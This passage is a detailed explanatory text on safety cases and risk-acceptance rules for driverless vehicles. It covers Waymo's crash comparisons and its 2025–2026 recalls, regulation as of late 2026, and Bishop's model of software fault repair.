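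Nolte and colleagues think people blame machine learning for too much. With or without machine learning, developers cannot foresee every situation on an open road, and they have to define the inputs and monitor the vehicle in service. Nolte and colleagues regard three problems as specific to learned components. Nobody can follow the interactions of so many parameters, a slight change in the input can change the output considerably, and safety depends on the quality of a dataset.

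The tanker example supports their view of where surprises come from. A hand-written program given the same reflection and missing the same laser pulses could drive into the tanker just as easily. Khlaaf acknowledges that ordinary software also fails only systematically, so Khlaaf's objection to hardware methods applies to it too.

After the crash, engineers working on a hand-written program can find the rule that treats a missing laser return as empty space, change it, and work out which other situations the change affects. With a trained network, they can add pictures of tankers and retrain it, but they may not know whether the network has learned about reflections or only about tankers, or whether it has become worse at something else. This uncertainty is a serious disadvantage if road surprises have a heavy tail, because a company can't make thousands of separate repairs and needs each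 one to cover a whole class of cases.

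## Safety cases and the acceptance of residual risk

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. For a driverless shuttle, the evidence may include a fault tree, a few proofs, a list of hazards and test results. None of these shows on its own that the shuttle is safe, so the safety case combines them into one argument.

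### The parts, and a fragment for the shuttle

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the shuttle stops for pedestrians". Evidence is whatever supports it, for example a test report. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, or why several smaller claims add up to a larger one. The context fixes what the words mean and where the claim applies, and the assumptions are statements that the argument relies on without supporting them. A short fragment for the shuttle could look like this:

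- Claim: the shuttle is acceptably safe to carry passengers.
  - Context: six named streets, in daylight, without fog or snow, at up to 20 miles an hour. "Acceptably safe" means no more deaths per mile than human drivers cause on the same streets.
  - Argument: all identified hazards are controlled.
    - Claim: the shuttle almost never loses its brakes. Evidence: the fault tree and failure data for the parts. Assumption: the two computers share no more than 5 per cent of their failures.
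    - Claim: the shuttle rarely brakes hard for harmless objects. Evidence: 370 track tests with plastic bags.
    - Claim: the remote assistant cannot release the brakes while someone is standing in front. Evidence: a proof about the release command. Assumption: the sensors report the person.

Even if all three lower claims are true, the shuttle may not be acceptably safe, because the hazard list may leave out the parked tanker with the polished steel back. The argument therefore depends on an unstated claim that any hazards missing from the list add only an acceptable amount of risk. Without that claim, a team that searches less carefully for hazards has less to prove, and a team that identified none could truthfully write that all identified hazards are controlled.

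### How current frameworks treat the missing claim

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles first published in 2020, addresses the problem with prompts and monitoring. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) describes its prompts as questions of the form "have you considered this?". A prompt about reflective surfaces might well lead the shuttle's team to consider the tanker. But somebody had to think of the prompts too, so answering them all makes a team's hazard analysis complete only relative to those prompts.

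The standard also calls for a plan to monitor the safety case after release. The company monitors its claims with safety performance indicators, which are measurements chosen to detect that a claim might be false. For the missing claim, the shuttle company could count hazardous events that match nothing on its hazard list. Suppose the engineers expect one such event in 10,000 miles and get five. If their estimate were right, five or more would occur in only about one of every 270 stretches of that length, so the list is probably less complete than they thought. Wagner and Carlan, whose consultancy helped write the standard, say that a violated claim may be a reason to ground the fleet. The drawback is that this correction depends on hazardous events happening on public roads.

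The University of York's *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) provides an argument template that includes the claim that all hazardous scenarios have been identified. Two further claims support it: that analysts properly examined the system's decisions and its interactions with its surroundings, and that somebody validated the result. The validation can be a review by an independent, qualified person or extra analysis, such as simulation. In the explanatory text, however, the claim is only that the scenarios have been "sufficiently identified", which is weaker than "all" and which a team could honestly make.

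SACE's method handles unforeseen hazards better than a plain list does. At each decision, analysts combine what is actually there, what the system has registered and what it could do next. When the shuttle approaches a possible obstacle, the obstacle is present or absent, the software registers one or doesn't, and the shuttle can carry on, slow down or stop, which makes 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combinations. In one of them, there is an obstacle, the software registers none and the shuttle carries on. This covers the tanker even if nobody has thought of tankers, because the combination applies whatever the reason the software missed it. However, the table of combinations doesn't show how often this one will occur, and it won't include standing passengers unless somebody put them in the model.

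Hawkins and colleagues add a separate claim that the system stays sufficiently safe when it operates outside its intended conditions, which gives some protection against an incomplete description of those conditions. Their guidance covers only the work done before release, and it takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given.

The robotaxi company Waymo has published its approach to building a safety case, but not the safety case itself. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) makes "absence of unreasonable risk" the top claim and sorts hazards by whether they come from the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour or the running of the service.

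*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria that Waymo reviews before a release. They include the state of the hazard analysis, cybersecurity, collision avoidance in staged conflicts, predicted collision rates compared with human drivers, obedience to traffic rules, and behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists. The ninth criterion comes closest to the missing claim. Under it, Waymo assesses how well testing covers reasonably foreseeable scenarios with a high potential for injury, and how confident it can be that few such scenarios remain unknown. One possible measure is the rate at which new scenarios of this kind turn up. This is the same kind of evidence as the Good-Turing estimate and has the same limits.

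The 2025 paper contains no numerical targets. Favarò and colleagues say that nobody can yet combine risks from such different sources into a single figure, so Waymo's committees weigh the twelve results together, and no criterion has formal priority. Outsiders can therefore see which criteria Waymo uses, but not how bad a result would have to be to stop a release. Favarò and colleagues also say that the criteria are not sufficient by themselves and depend on good safety management.

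When Waymo approves a release, it limits how many miles the fleet may drive, where it may drive, and how fast the new software spreads. These limits are useful because the hazard list may be incomplete. Suppose a new release has an unlisted hazard that would seriously injure someone once every million miles on average. If the company allows 100,000 miles before the next review, there is about a 10 per cent chance that the hazard injures someone before then. If the fleet instead drove two million miles in the first week, the hazard would injure about two people that week.

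### Defeaters, and how doubts add up

People who write a safety case are looking for reasons to believe it. To counteract this, many practitioners now also write down defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false or its evidence insufficient. In the shuttle's safety case, one defeater for the claim about plastic bags is that wet bags might look different in the laser scanner's data, so the claim may be false. Another is that the testers threw all 370 bags from the same side of the track, which weakens the tests as evidence but doesn't suggest that the claim is false.

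Defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the safety argument, are central to Assurance 2.0, an approach that the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby set out in *Assurance 2.0: A Manifesto* (2020) and have developed since. The team investigates each defeater, then refutes it, changes the system or the argument, or openly accepts it as a residual doubt with small enough consequences. The safety case keeps a record of this, so a reviewer can see which objections the team considered. The team is finished when no credible doubt remains that could change the decision.

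Bloomfield and Rushby also want each step of the argument to be deductive wherever possible, so that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be too. The shuttle fragment fails this test because "all identified hazards are controlled" does not imply "the shuttle is acceptably safe". Its developers would have to add the claim that controlling the identified hazards is enough, and then find support for it. Adding the claim doesn't remove the doubt, but it lets people challenge the assumption directly. A team can still overlook a defeater, just as it can overlook a hazard.

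With deductive steps, it is possible to work out how doubts about the smaller claims affect the larger one. Suppose a conclusion needs ten sub-claims, all of which must be true, and an assessor is 99 per cent confident in each. If they are independent, the confidence that all ten are true is

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904.

If a safety case depends on ten independent claims, each held with 99 per cent confidence, there is nearly a one-in-ten chance that at least one is false. If the claims are not independent, that chance is still at most 10 per cent, the sum of the ten doubts, and it falls to 1 per cent if the claims are all true or all false together. To have 99 per cent confidence in the conclusion with independent claims, the assessor would need about 99.9 per cent confidence in each.

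If the case also needs an eleventh claim, that the identified hazards are enough, and the assessor is only 80 per cent confident in it, the total falls to about 72 per cent. If the company then spends a year raising the other ten claims, which are easier to support, from 99 to 99.9 per cent each, the total rises only to 79 per cent, because it can't exceed the assessor's confidence in the weakest claim.

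A total of 72 per cent means that the argument has a 28 per cent chance of containing a false claim. This isn't the shuttle's chance of an accident, because a false claim might turn out to be harmless. The inputs are also judgements. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway's *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments* (2017) found little evidence that the proposed methods give trustworthy results, and showed that they can produce implausible ones. The arithmetic is more useful for finding the weakest claim than for deciding whether 72 per cent is enough.

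### Nimrod, and the case against safety cases

On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The fire most likely started when fuel reached a very hot air duct. Over the preceding years, BAE Systems had drawn up the Nimrod's safety case for the Ministry of Defence, with QinetiQ as independent adviser.

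The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss, and *The Nimrod Review* (2009) is scathing about the safety case. The people involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm that belief. BAE Systems presented the task as complete although it had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and about 30 per cent unclassified. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident.

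Leveson thinks the problem extends beyond one bad example, because someone whose job is to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. In hazard analysis, by contrast, analysts start by assuming that the system could be dangerous and look for how. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Leveson also pointed out that most writing on safety cases is opinion or instructions, with hardly any data on whether safety cases work.

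There is still little data on whether safety cases reduce accidents, and better data would be hard to get because governments usually impose safety cases after a disaster, along with many other changes. Britain required them for offshore platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988, but it also moved responsibility for offshore safety to a different regulator. Any later fall in accidents could be due to either change, or to neither. Meanwhile, airliners became extremely safe under detailed rules that don't require a single overall safety case.

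Defenders of safety cases reply that the Nimrod case failed because people did it badly. Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be shorter, renamed "risk cases", and written by people who know the system, rather than abolished. Holloway has argued that the aviation software standard also contains an argument, though an unwritten one, and that writing it out lets people see what it depends on. Detailed rules draw on long experience with similar machines, which nobody yet has with driverless vehicles, and Wagner and Carlan value safety cases because such cases leave room for new technology.

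The defence is persuasive that an explicit argument is needed, but it doesn't show that producing one prevents accidents. Leveson's worry about bias applies most strongly when a company judges its own product. Waymo acknowledges this worry in its 2023 paper. It separates the people who write its safety case from those who run the methods the case describes, and another independent reviewer checks for bias, but all of them work inside the company.

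### Four rules for accepting what remains

Even a perfect safety case would need a definition of "acceptably safe". An invented example helps compare the main candidate definitions. Suppose that, per billion miles in the kind of traffic where the shuttles run, human drivers kill nine vehicle occupants and two pedestrians, while the shuttles kill three occupants and four pedestrians.

Under the principle usually called positive risk balance, an automated vehicle is acceptable if it causes less harm overall than a human driver. The shuttles meet this test because they cause seven deaths instead of eleven. A German government ethics commission adopted the principle in 2017. The best argument for it is that more people die when safer vehicles are delayed. If a tenth of American driving moved to cars that were only 10 per cent safer, about 370 fewer people would die each year at the 2025 death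 toll. Comparing total deaths also takes account of hazards that nobody listed.

Measuring whether automated vehicles cause fewer deaths overall than human drivers takes hundreds of millions of miles, and the result depends on which human drivers are chosen for comparison. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, note that the death rate per mile in Pennsylvania differs about fivefold between the safest and most dangerous types of road. They also describe a "risk subsidy", in which the benefit of another safety feature hides the harm done by the computer driver. Suppose ordinary cars cause 100 deaths, the same cars with automatic emergency braking would cause 80, and cars with both emergency braking and a computer driver cause 90. The maker can truthfully advertise a 10 per cent improvement, although adding the computer driver causes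 12.5 per cent more deaths than emergency braking alone.

The main British rule is that a risk must be **as low as reasonably practicable**. An operator must keep reducing it until the cost of the next measure would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose an extra radar would halve the pedestrian deaths expected over a shuttle's 300,000-mile life, from 0.0012 to 0.0006. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, roughly the figure British officials use, the radar's benefit is £1,200 per shuttle. A £500 radar is clearly compulsory, and a £2,000 one probably is too, since a cost somewhat above the benefit is not grossly disproportionate. A £100,000 radar is not compulsory, because it would cost more than 80 times the benefit.

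A major strength of the rule is that it requires developers to make cheap safety improvements even if their vehicles already outperform human drivers. Engineers can also apply it before accident statistics exist, as long as they can estimate what a measure would achieve. It is much less useful for unknown hazards, because nobody can weigh the costs and benefits of guarding against a danger that nobody has identified.

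The prevailing rule in the United States and the European Union is the absence of unreasonable risk. The car industry's own definition is nearly circular, since it calls a risk unreasonable if people judge it unacceptable in the circumstances by society's moral standards. American regulators decide whether a risk is unreasonable by considering, among other things, how useful the product is, how severe and likely the harm is, and whether a better design is feasible.

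Koopman and Widen explain that US regulators apply the rule to particular features rather than to a vehicle's overall record. The rule works best this way. If the shuttles' extra pedestrian deaths came from a failure to see people next to lamp posts, the regulator could demand a repair without first proving that the shuttles were worse than human drivers overall. The regulator used this kind of reasoning to recall the cars that rolled through stop signs. The weakness is that recalls come after the vehicles are on the road, and until then the company decides for itself what is reasonable.

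Koopman and Widen regard a positive risk balance as necessary but not sufficient. The shuttles in the example have doubled the deaths of pedestrians, who get no benefit from riding in them. They would not accept this shift in risk, particularly when it falls on vulnerable groups such as children or disabled people. They also argue that a good average safety record should not excuse negligence, such as when a vehicle runs a red light and kills someone. Courts don't excuse a human driver's drunken crash because of forty years of careful driving, and Koopman and Widen want the same standard for a computer driver, with the manufacturer held responsible.

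Koopman and Widen also don't want companies to excuse crashes by blaming other drivers. A robotaxi that brakes for no visible reason may be hit from behind twice as often as other cars, with the other driver legally at fault every time. They therefore want a vehicle to compare well with human drivers both in the crashes it causes and in all the crashes it is involved in.

This view is appealing because it matches how people judge harm elsewhere in life, and a technology that ignores it may lose public support even while saving lives. But it has a drawback, which Koopman and Widen partly concede. If no design could bring the pedestrian deaths back down to two, a strict ban on shifting risk would keep the shuttles off the road, and four more people would die per billion miles. Somebody must also choose the groups. If a regulator compares 20 groups whose risk has not actually changed, and tests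 each at the usual 5 per cent level, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will look worse off by luck.

The rules need not conflict in this example, since the cheap radar brings pedestrian deaths back to two and satisfies all of them. More generally, the rules compensate for one another's weaknesses. The overall balance takes years to measure, but it includes hazards that nobody listed. The other rules can be applied early, though only to hazards that somebody has identified.

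### What the law requires in December 2026

The new United Nations rules on automated driving centre on the safety case. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum in Geneva adopted two closely related texts, Global Technical Regulation 26 and a draft that will become UN Regulation 185. Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, and monitor and report on its performance in service. According to electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the vehicle must be at least as safe as an attentive and competent human driver.

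The rules set few numerical thresholds for passing. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a collection of UN meeting reports, records an explanation that the rules rely more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring than on strict tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft global regulation, found no quantitative requirements, only general ones, such as that the system's driving must not cause a collision. The authorities can ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests. Much therefore depends on how well they can judge a safety argument. The details of assessment are still unsettled, and GlobalAutoRegs lists a British paper from September 2026 that identifies requirements in Regulation 185 with no matching provision for assessing them.

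Regulation 185 is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) predicted that it would take effect within about a month, but the United Nations' (2026) treaty notice of 30 July gives countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties object. Even then, vehicles will still need approval from national authorities. The global regulation has no direct force, and each country that has signed the underlying agreement decides whether and how to put it into its own law.

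In the European Union, an authority must approve a vehicle type before anyone can sell it. Since 2022, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 has set out what makers of fully automated vehicles must show, including an audited safety management system and freedom from unreasonable risk. As adopted, it gives an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, about a third of the current American road death rate. UN vehicle regulations can apply in the EU as requirements or as alternatives to EU rules (European Commission, 2025).

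In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles. These must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads safer overall. The Act leaves much of the detail of authorisation to later regulations, and the government plans to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027. Operators of offshore platforms and nuclear sites are already legally required to produce safety cases.

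American federal law does not require a safety case for a driverless vehicle. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, which mostly concern equipment and crash protection, and NHTSA can force a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable risk. In 2026 the agency withdrew a proposed voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). In July, the Transportation Secretary called for mandatory safety management systems (Holland & Knight, 2026), but requiring them would take new rules or legislation.

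NHTSA is also rewriting its guidance on automated driving for the first time since 2017. The new guidance will be voluntary and may include a chapter on safety cases. The public can comment until 31 July 2027.

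## Reliability reached in service: aircraft, trains and driverless cars

The new UN rules require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in service, where they can count failures instead of predicting them. As with test results, the value of such a count depends on how many hours or miles it covers, how much the surroundings varied and whether the design stayed the same.

### Airliners and driverless metros

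Airliners have been landing automatically with passengers since the 1960s, and in many newer models, computers also move the surfaces that steer the aircraft. People arrange the surroundings to suit these systems. Air traffic controllers keep other aircraft at a distance, and airports keep the runway clear and protect the radio beam that guides an automatic landing. Manufacturers need official approval to change the software, so a version often stays in service for years.

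*Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* (Bishop, 2013) compares the airlines' safety record with what testing can demonstrate. Realistic tests might show that a critical system fails dangerously no more than once in 10,000 hours. If every airliner had 100 such systems, each failing at that rate with fatal results, the world's airliners would have had about 500,000 fatal accidents in the 50 million hours they flew each year at the time. They actually had about 40 accidents a year from all causes, including pilot error.

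These figures also give a rough upper limit on how often a critical system causes an accident. Forty accidents in 50 million hours is 8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. If the 100 critical systems had caused all of them, each system would have averaged 8 × 10⁻⁹ accidents per hour. Most accidents have other causes, so the true average may well be close to the target of 10⁻⁹.

Pilots are partly responsible for this record. If an automatic landing goes wrong and the crew climbs away to try again, the failure is not counted as an accident. An average can also hide a bad design, such as the MCAS software that contributed to two Boeing 737 MAX crashes within five months.

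Driverless metros have carried passengers since the early 1980s. They have no driver to step in, but their surroundings are even simpler. Fences, tunnels and often platform doors keep people off the track, the signalling system tracks every train, and a train in trouble can nearly always stop. Decades of service are good evidence that this arrangement works. Calculating a failure rate would require consistent counts of accidents and train-hours, and the result still wouldn't apply to a vehicle on an open street.

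### Waymo's 271 million miles

Robotaxis operate in an open environment, where anyone can step, cycle or drive into their path. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026, with about 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is about nine million hours. When Bishop was writing, the world's airliners flew that many hours in about two months.

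Waymo compares its crashes with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, whoever was at fault:

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |
| Injury involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
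| Injury involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% fewer |
| Injury when one vehicle ran into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% fewer |

The counts in the first three rows follow from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. Three serious crashes is a small number, but chance cannot explain the gap between 3 and 58. The 95 per cent confidence interval for a count of three extends up to about nine, which would still be roughly 85 per cent fewer than 58.

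The comparison depends on the figures for human drivers, which Waymo's researchers calculate in four steps:

1. They take police-reported crashes and estimated mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, leaving out freeways.
2. They count the vehicles in crashes instead of the crashes themselves. A crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average, and Waymo's own rate counts each of its cars that crashes. Counting human crashes only once would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.
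3. They give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile.
4. For crashes with any injury, they allow for the estimated 32 per cent that nobody reports to the police.

The fourth step raises human drivers' injury-crash rate by almost half. Without it, Waymo would have 74 per cent fewer injury crashes instead of 82. The researchers don't make this adjustment for serious injuries and airbag deployments, so those two comparisons may slightly understate Waymo's advantage.

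Human drivers' injury-crash rate varies far more from city to city than Waymo's. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, while Waymo's rate ranges from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. Waymo's rate is therefore 90 per cent below the human rate in San Francisco but 65 per cent below it in Los Angeles. If human drivers everywhere crashed as rarely as those in Phoenix, Waymo would still have about 66 per cent fewer injury crashes.

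Waymo's comparison with human drivers still doesn't adjust for time of day, because the company lacks the data, and human crash rates are higher late at night. Empty robotaxis have no occupants to injure, but this probably explains little of the gap, because airbags open whether or not anyone is inside and airbag crashes fell by just as much. More importantly, the human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers. The comparison therefore measures the effect of replacing the average driver, whereas the new UN and British rules refer to a competent driver who is careful or attentive.

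### Outside reviews, deaths and missing data

Waymo (2026) published a statement by Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan about the previous set of results. She thought that their consistency across locations supported the conclusions and that the methods reflected significant attention to the difficulty of making a fair comparison.

The Understanding AI article *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examined 78 crashes involving driverless Waymos between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in another 12, a vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from a different direction. When the Waymos made mistakes, it was almost always by being too cautious. The crash descriptions come from Waymo's own reports, but a federal order requires the company to file them, and NHTSA can investigate inconsistencies.

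One of these crashes falls outside Waymo's comparison, which includes only crashes in which something touches the Waymo. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. Two minutes later, an SUV tried to drive around it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Police data on human drivers also leave out vehicles that nothing touched, so the same rule applies to both sides. But if robotaxis stop in odd places more often than people do, they may contribute to crashes that appear on neither side of the comparison.

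The data do not show whether Waymo's cars are involved in fewer deaths. At the 2025 national rate, about three people would die in 271 million miles of human driving, which is too few for a useful comparison. Waymo also considers its mileage insufficient. Deaths belong to the "serious injury or worse" category, so at most three of the crashes in the comparison were fatal, apart from any for which Waymo is still waiting for a police report. *Data* (2026), an Arizona news article, reports one death in the federal data for June 2025 to May 2026. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and fell into the road, where an oncoming car hit the rider and drove off.

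Waymo also pools the miles from all its software versions, because each version has too few on its own. The record is therefore strong evidence that the company has developed and released software well so far, but weaker evidence about the version now on the road. The comparison also leaves out freeways, because Waymo has driven too little on them.

Zoox and Tesla also claim that their vehicles are safer than human drivers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). To check such a claim, outsiders would need mileage, crash counts and a benchmark like Waymo's. Crash rates also miss some fleet-wide failures. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reports that at least a hundred of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in traffic in a Chinese city in April, and that a power cut had earlier stopped Waymo's cars in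 the middle of San Francisco streets.

### Stopped school buses

Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove on.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The company had programmed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including buses. This feature had not caused the problem until a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do, which the feature relied on. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and moved on.

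Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and all 3,067 affected cars had new software by 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions when it filed the recall on 10 December.

The August release may not explain every case. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) counts six incidents in Atlanta since May 2025. The Austin school district documented 19 incidents. In one of these, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were getting on and off buses. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving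 around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that, according to the district, Waymo refused, and that by 1 December the company had received a 20th citation in Austin, after the date of the fix.

At least one later case had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigators, describes an empty Waymo that stopped correctly for a bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus during that stop.

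On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents reported in its investigation had happened after the fix. In a reply quoted in The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), Waymo pointed to significant improvements and said it had received no citations since March.

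Both statements can be true. The faulty release was on the road for about two months, but nearly a year passed between the fix and the query, and Waymo's weekly mileage rose from two million miles to more than four million. Most incidents could therefore have happened after the fix even if they had become much rarer per mile. The incidents after the fix still show that it was incomplete.

Waymo's reply is also evidence that citations became much less frequent. The 12 citations came in about seven weeks, or 1.7 a week. There were none in the roughly 20 weeks of school from April to early November 2026. The 3/t rule therefore puts the new rate below 0.15 a week, less than a tenth of the old one. However, a car can pass a bus without being cited, so NHTSA's investigators need the full list of incidents.

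### Flooded roads and closed freeway lanes

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of a road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says that the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. The sensors had worked, but the software responded wrongly. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reports that the water swept the car into a creek in San Antonio.

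The same day, Waymo restricted driving at times and places where faster roads might flood. It recalled 3,791 vehicles in May while still working on a permanent remedy. On 20 May, a Waymo in Atlanta drove through flooded streets several times and left its passenger, a journalist, stranded. Waymo then paused service in six cities. It paused again in San Francisco in November, when several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams, according to *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026). These later cases may not involve the same fault, since the recall concerned faster roads and it is safer for a car to stop before deep water. But restrictions based on weather and maps can only work where somebody has anticipated the flood.

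The freeway failures more clearly recurred. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers the events up to June. The main account of the autumn events is a Reuters story on Waymo's later filing, which Boursorama published in French translation as *Waymo explique que ce rappel fait suite à 11 nouveaux incidents*.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the response to closures. |
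| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo installed software meant to recognise roadworks better and give them higher priority. Freeway driving resumed from 25 June. |
| 1 October to 9 November | Cars entered closed freeway lanes in 11 incidents. |
| 6 November | Waymo changed where its cars could drive, to reduce their exposure to closed lanes. Three of the 11 incidents followed on 9 November. |
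| 11 November | California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. |
| 19 November | Waymo filed a recall of nearly 4,500 vehicles. |

California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's cars "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). The department cited three cars that had entered roadworks on US 101 and another that had tried to pass police vehicles slowing traffic on Interstate 280. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, an Associated Press story in The Straits Times, dates the roadworks incident to 5 November. This may be a separate event from the three incidents of 9 November, or one of the dates may be wrong.

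Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed lanes. It suspended freeway service in other states too. *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, in The Straits Times, reports that the company was still working on the remedy when it filed the recall. A second recall filed the same day followed a collision in May, in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions but then temporarily lost sight of the officer. Waymo had already finished the software update for this second recall on 6 November.

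### Bishop's limit on the number of accidents

The 3/t rule assumes that a system has a constant failure rate. Bishop pointed out that software's failure rate need not stay constant, because engineers can remove a fault from every copy after it causes a failure.

Suppose a program has one dangerous fault. Each time it causes a failure, engineers have a probability p_fix of diagnosing it and repairing it for good. The first failure is then the last with probability p_fix, the second is the last with probability (1 − p_fix) × p_fix, and so on. The expected number of failures is

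Σ n(1 − p_fix)ⁿ⁻¹ p_fix = 1 / p_fix.

With N such faults, the expected number of failures is at most N / p_fix. If each failure leads to an accident with probability p_acc, the expected number of accidents over the fleet's whole life is at most

N × p_acc / p_fix.

This limit does not depend on the failure rate or the size of the fleet. A larger fleet will run into the faults sooner, so engineers will also remove them sooner.

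Bishop gives the example of an aircraft computer with one dangerous fault. After each failure, engineers have only a one-in-ten chance of fixing the fault, mainly because they have to reconstruct what happened from flight recordings. One failure in 1,000 causes an accident. If airlines ground the fleet during each repair, the fault causes an average of ten failures and 0.01 accidents before engineers fix it.

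If the aircraft keep flying while engineers repair the fault, more failures occur. Bishop assumes that the manufacturer sells ten computers a month, that each is in use 60 per cent of the time, and that the fault causes a failure once in 10,000 hours. If each repair takes three months, the limits roughly double to 21 failures and 0.021 accidents.

Over five years, this fleet would run for about 7.9 million hours. (Bishop gives 16 million, apparently leaving out a factor of one half from the paper's formula.) The average accident rate is then at most 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, compared with 10⁻⁷ if nobody fixed the fault. Early passengers could face a much higher risk than the average. Bishop acknowledged that regulators did not accept the argument at the time.

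### Testing the model on Waymo's repairs

Bishop expected engineers to almost always repair a critical fault once they had diagnosed it. Cars drove into coned-off lanes after the new software in June and again after the restrictions of 6 November, which is evidence against applying that expectation to driving software. Two failures in a row would happen one time in 100 if each attempted fix had a 90 per cent chance of working, and one time in four if each had a 50 per cent chance.

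Still, the model counts a partial repair as a failure. The June software may have made these incidents rarer per freeway mile, but an outsider would need the freeway mileage before and after the update to find out.

The school-bus incidents are harder to interpret. If the later ones came from the same clash between features, the repair failed. If they had other causes, such as the remote assistant's wrong answer, the repair may have worked, and N was larger than the engineers thought. Either would raise Bishop's limit. Earlier recalls may fit the model better. KTVU's *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes* (2025) lists repairs after collisions with a towed vehicle, a utility pole, and gates and chains. The later recalls, for school buses, floods and freeways, concern other failures, so the earlier repairs may have held.

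The model also assumes that nobody adds new faults, but the August 2025 release introduced the school-bus behaviour. Suppose a company releases software every month, and each release adds half a dangerous fault on average. After five years, the program will have had 31 faults instead of Bishop's one. With the other figures unchanged, the limit rises from 0.01 accidents to 0.31, and it keeps rising as long as the releases continue. On open roads, N may also be very large from the start, because of the heavy tail of rare conditions.

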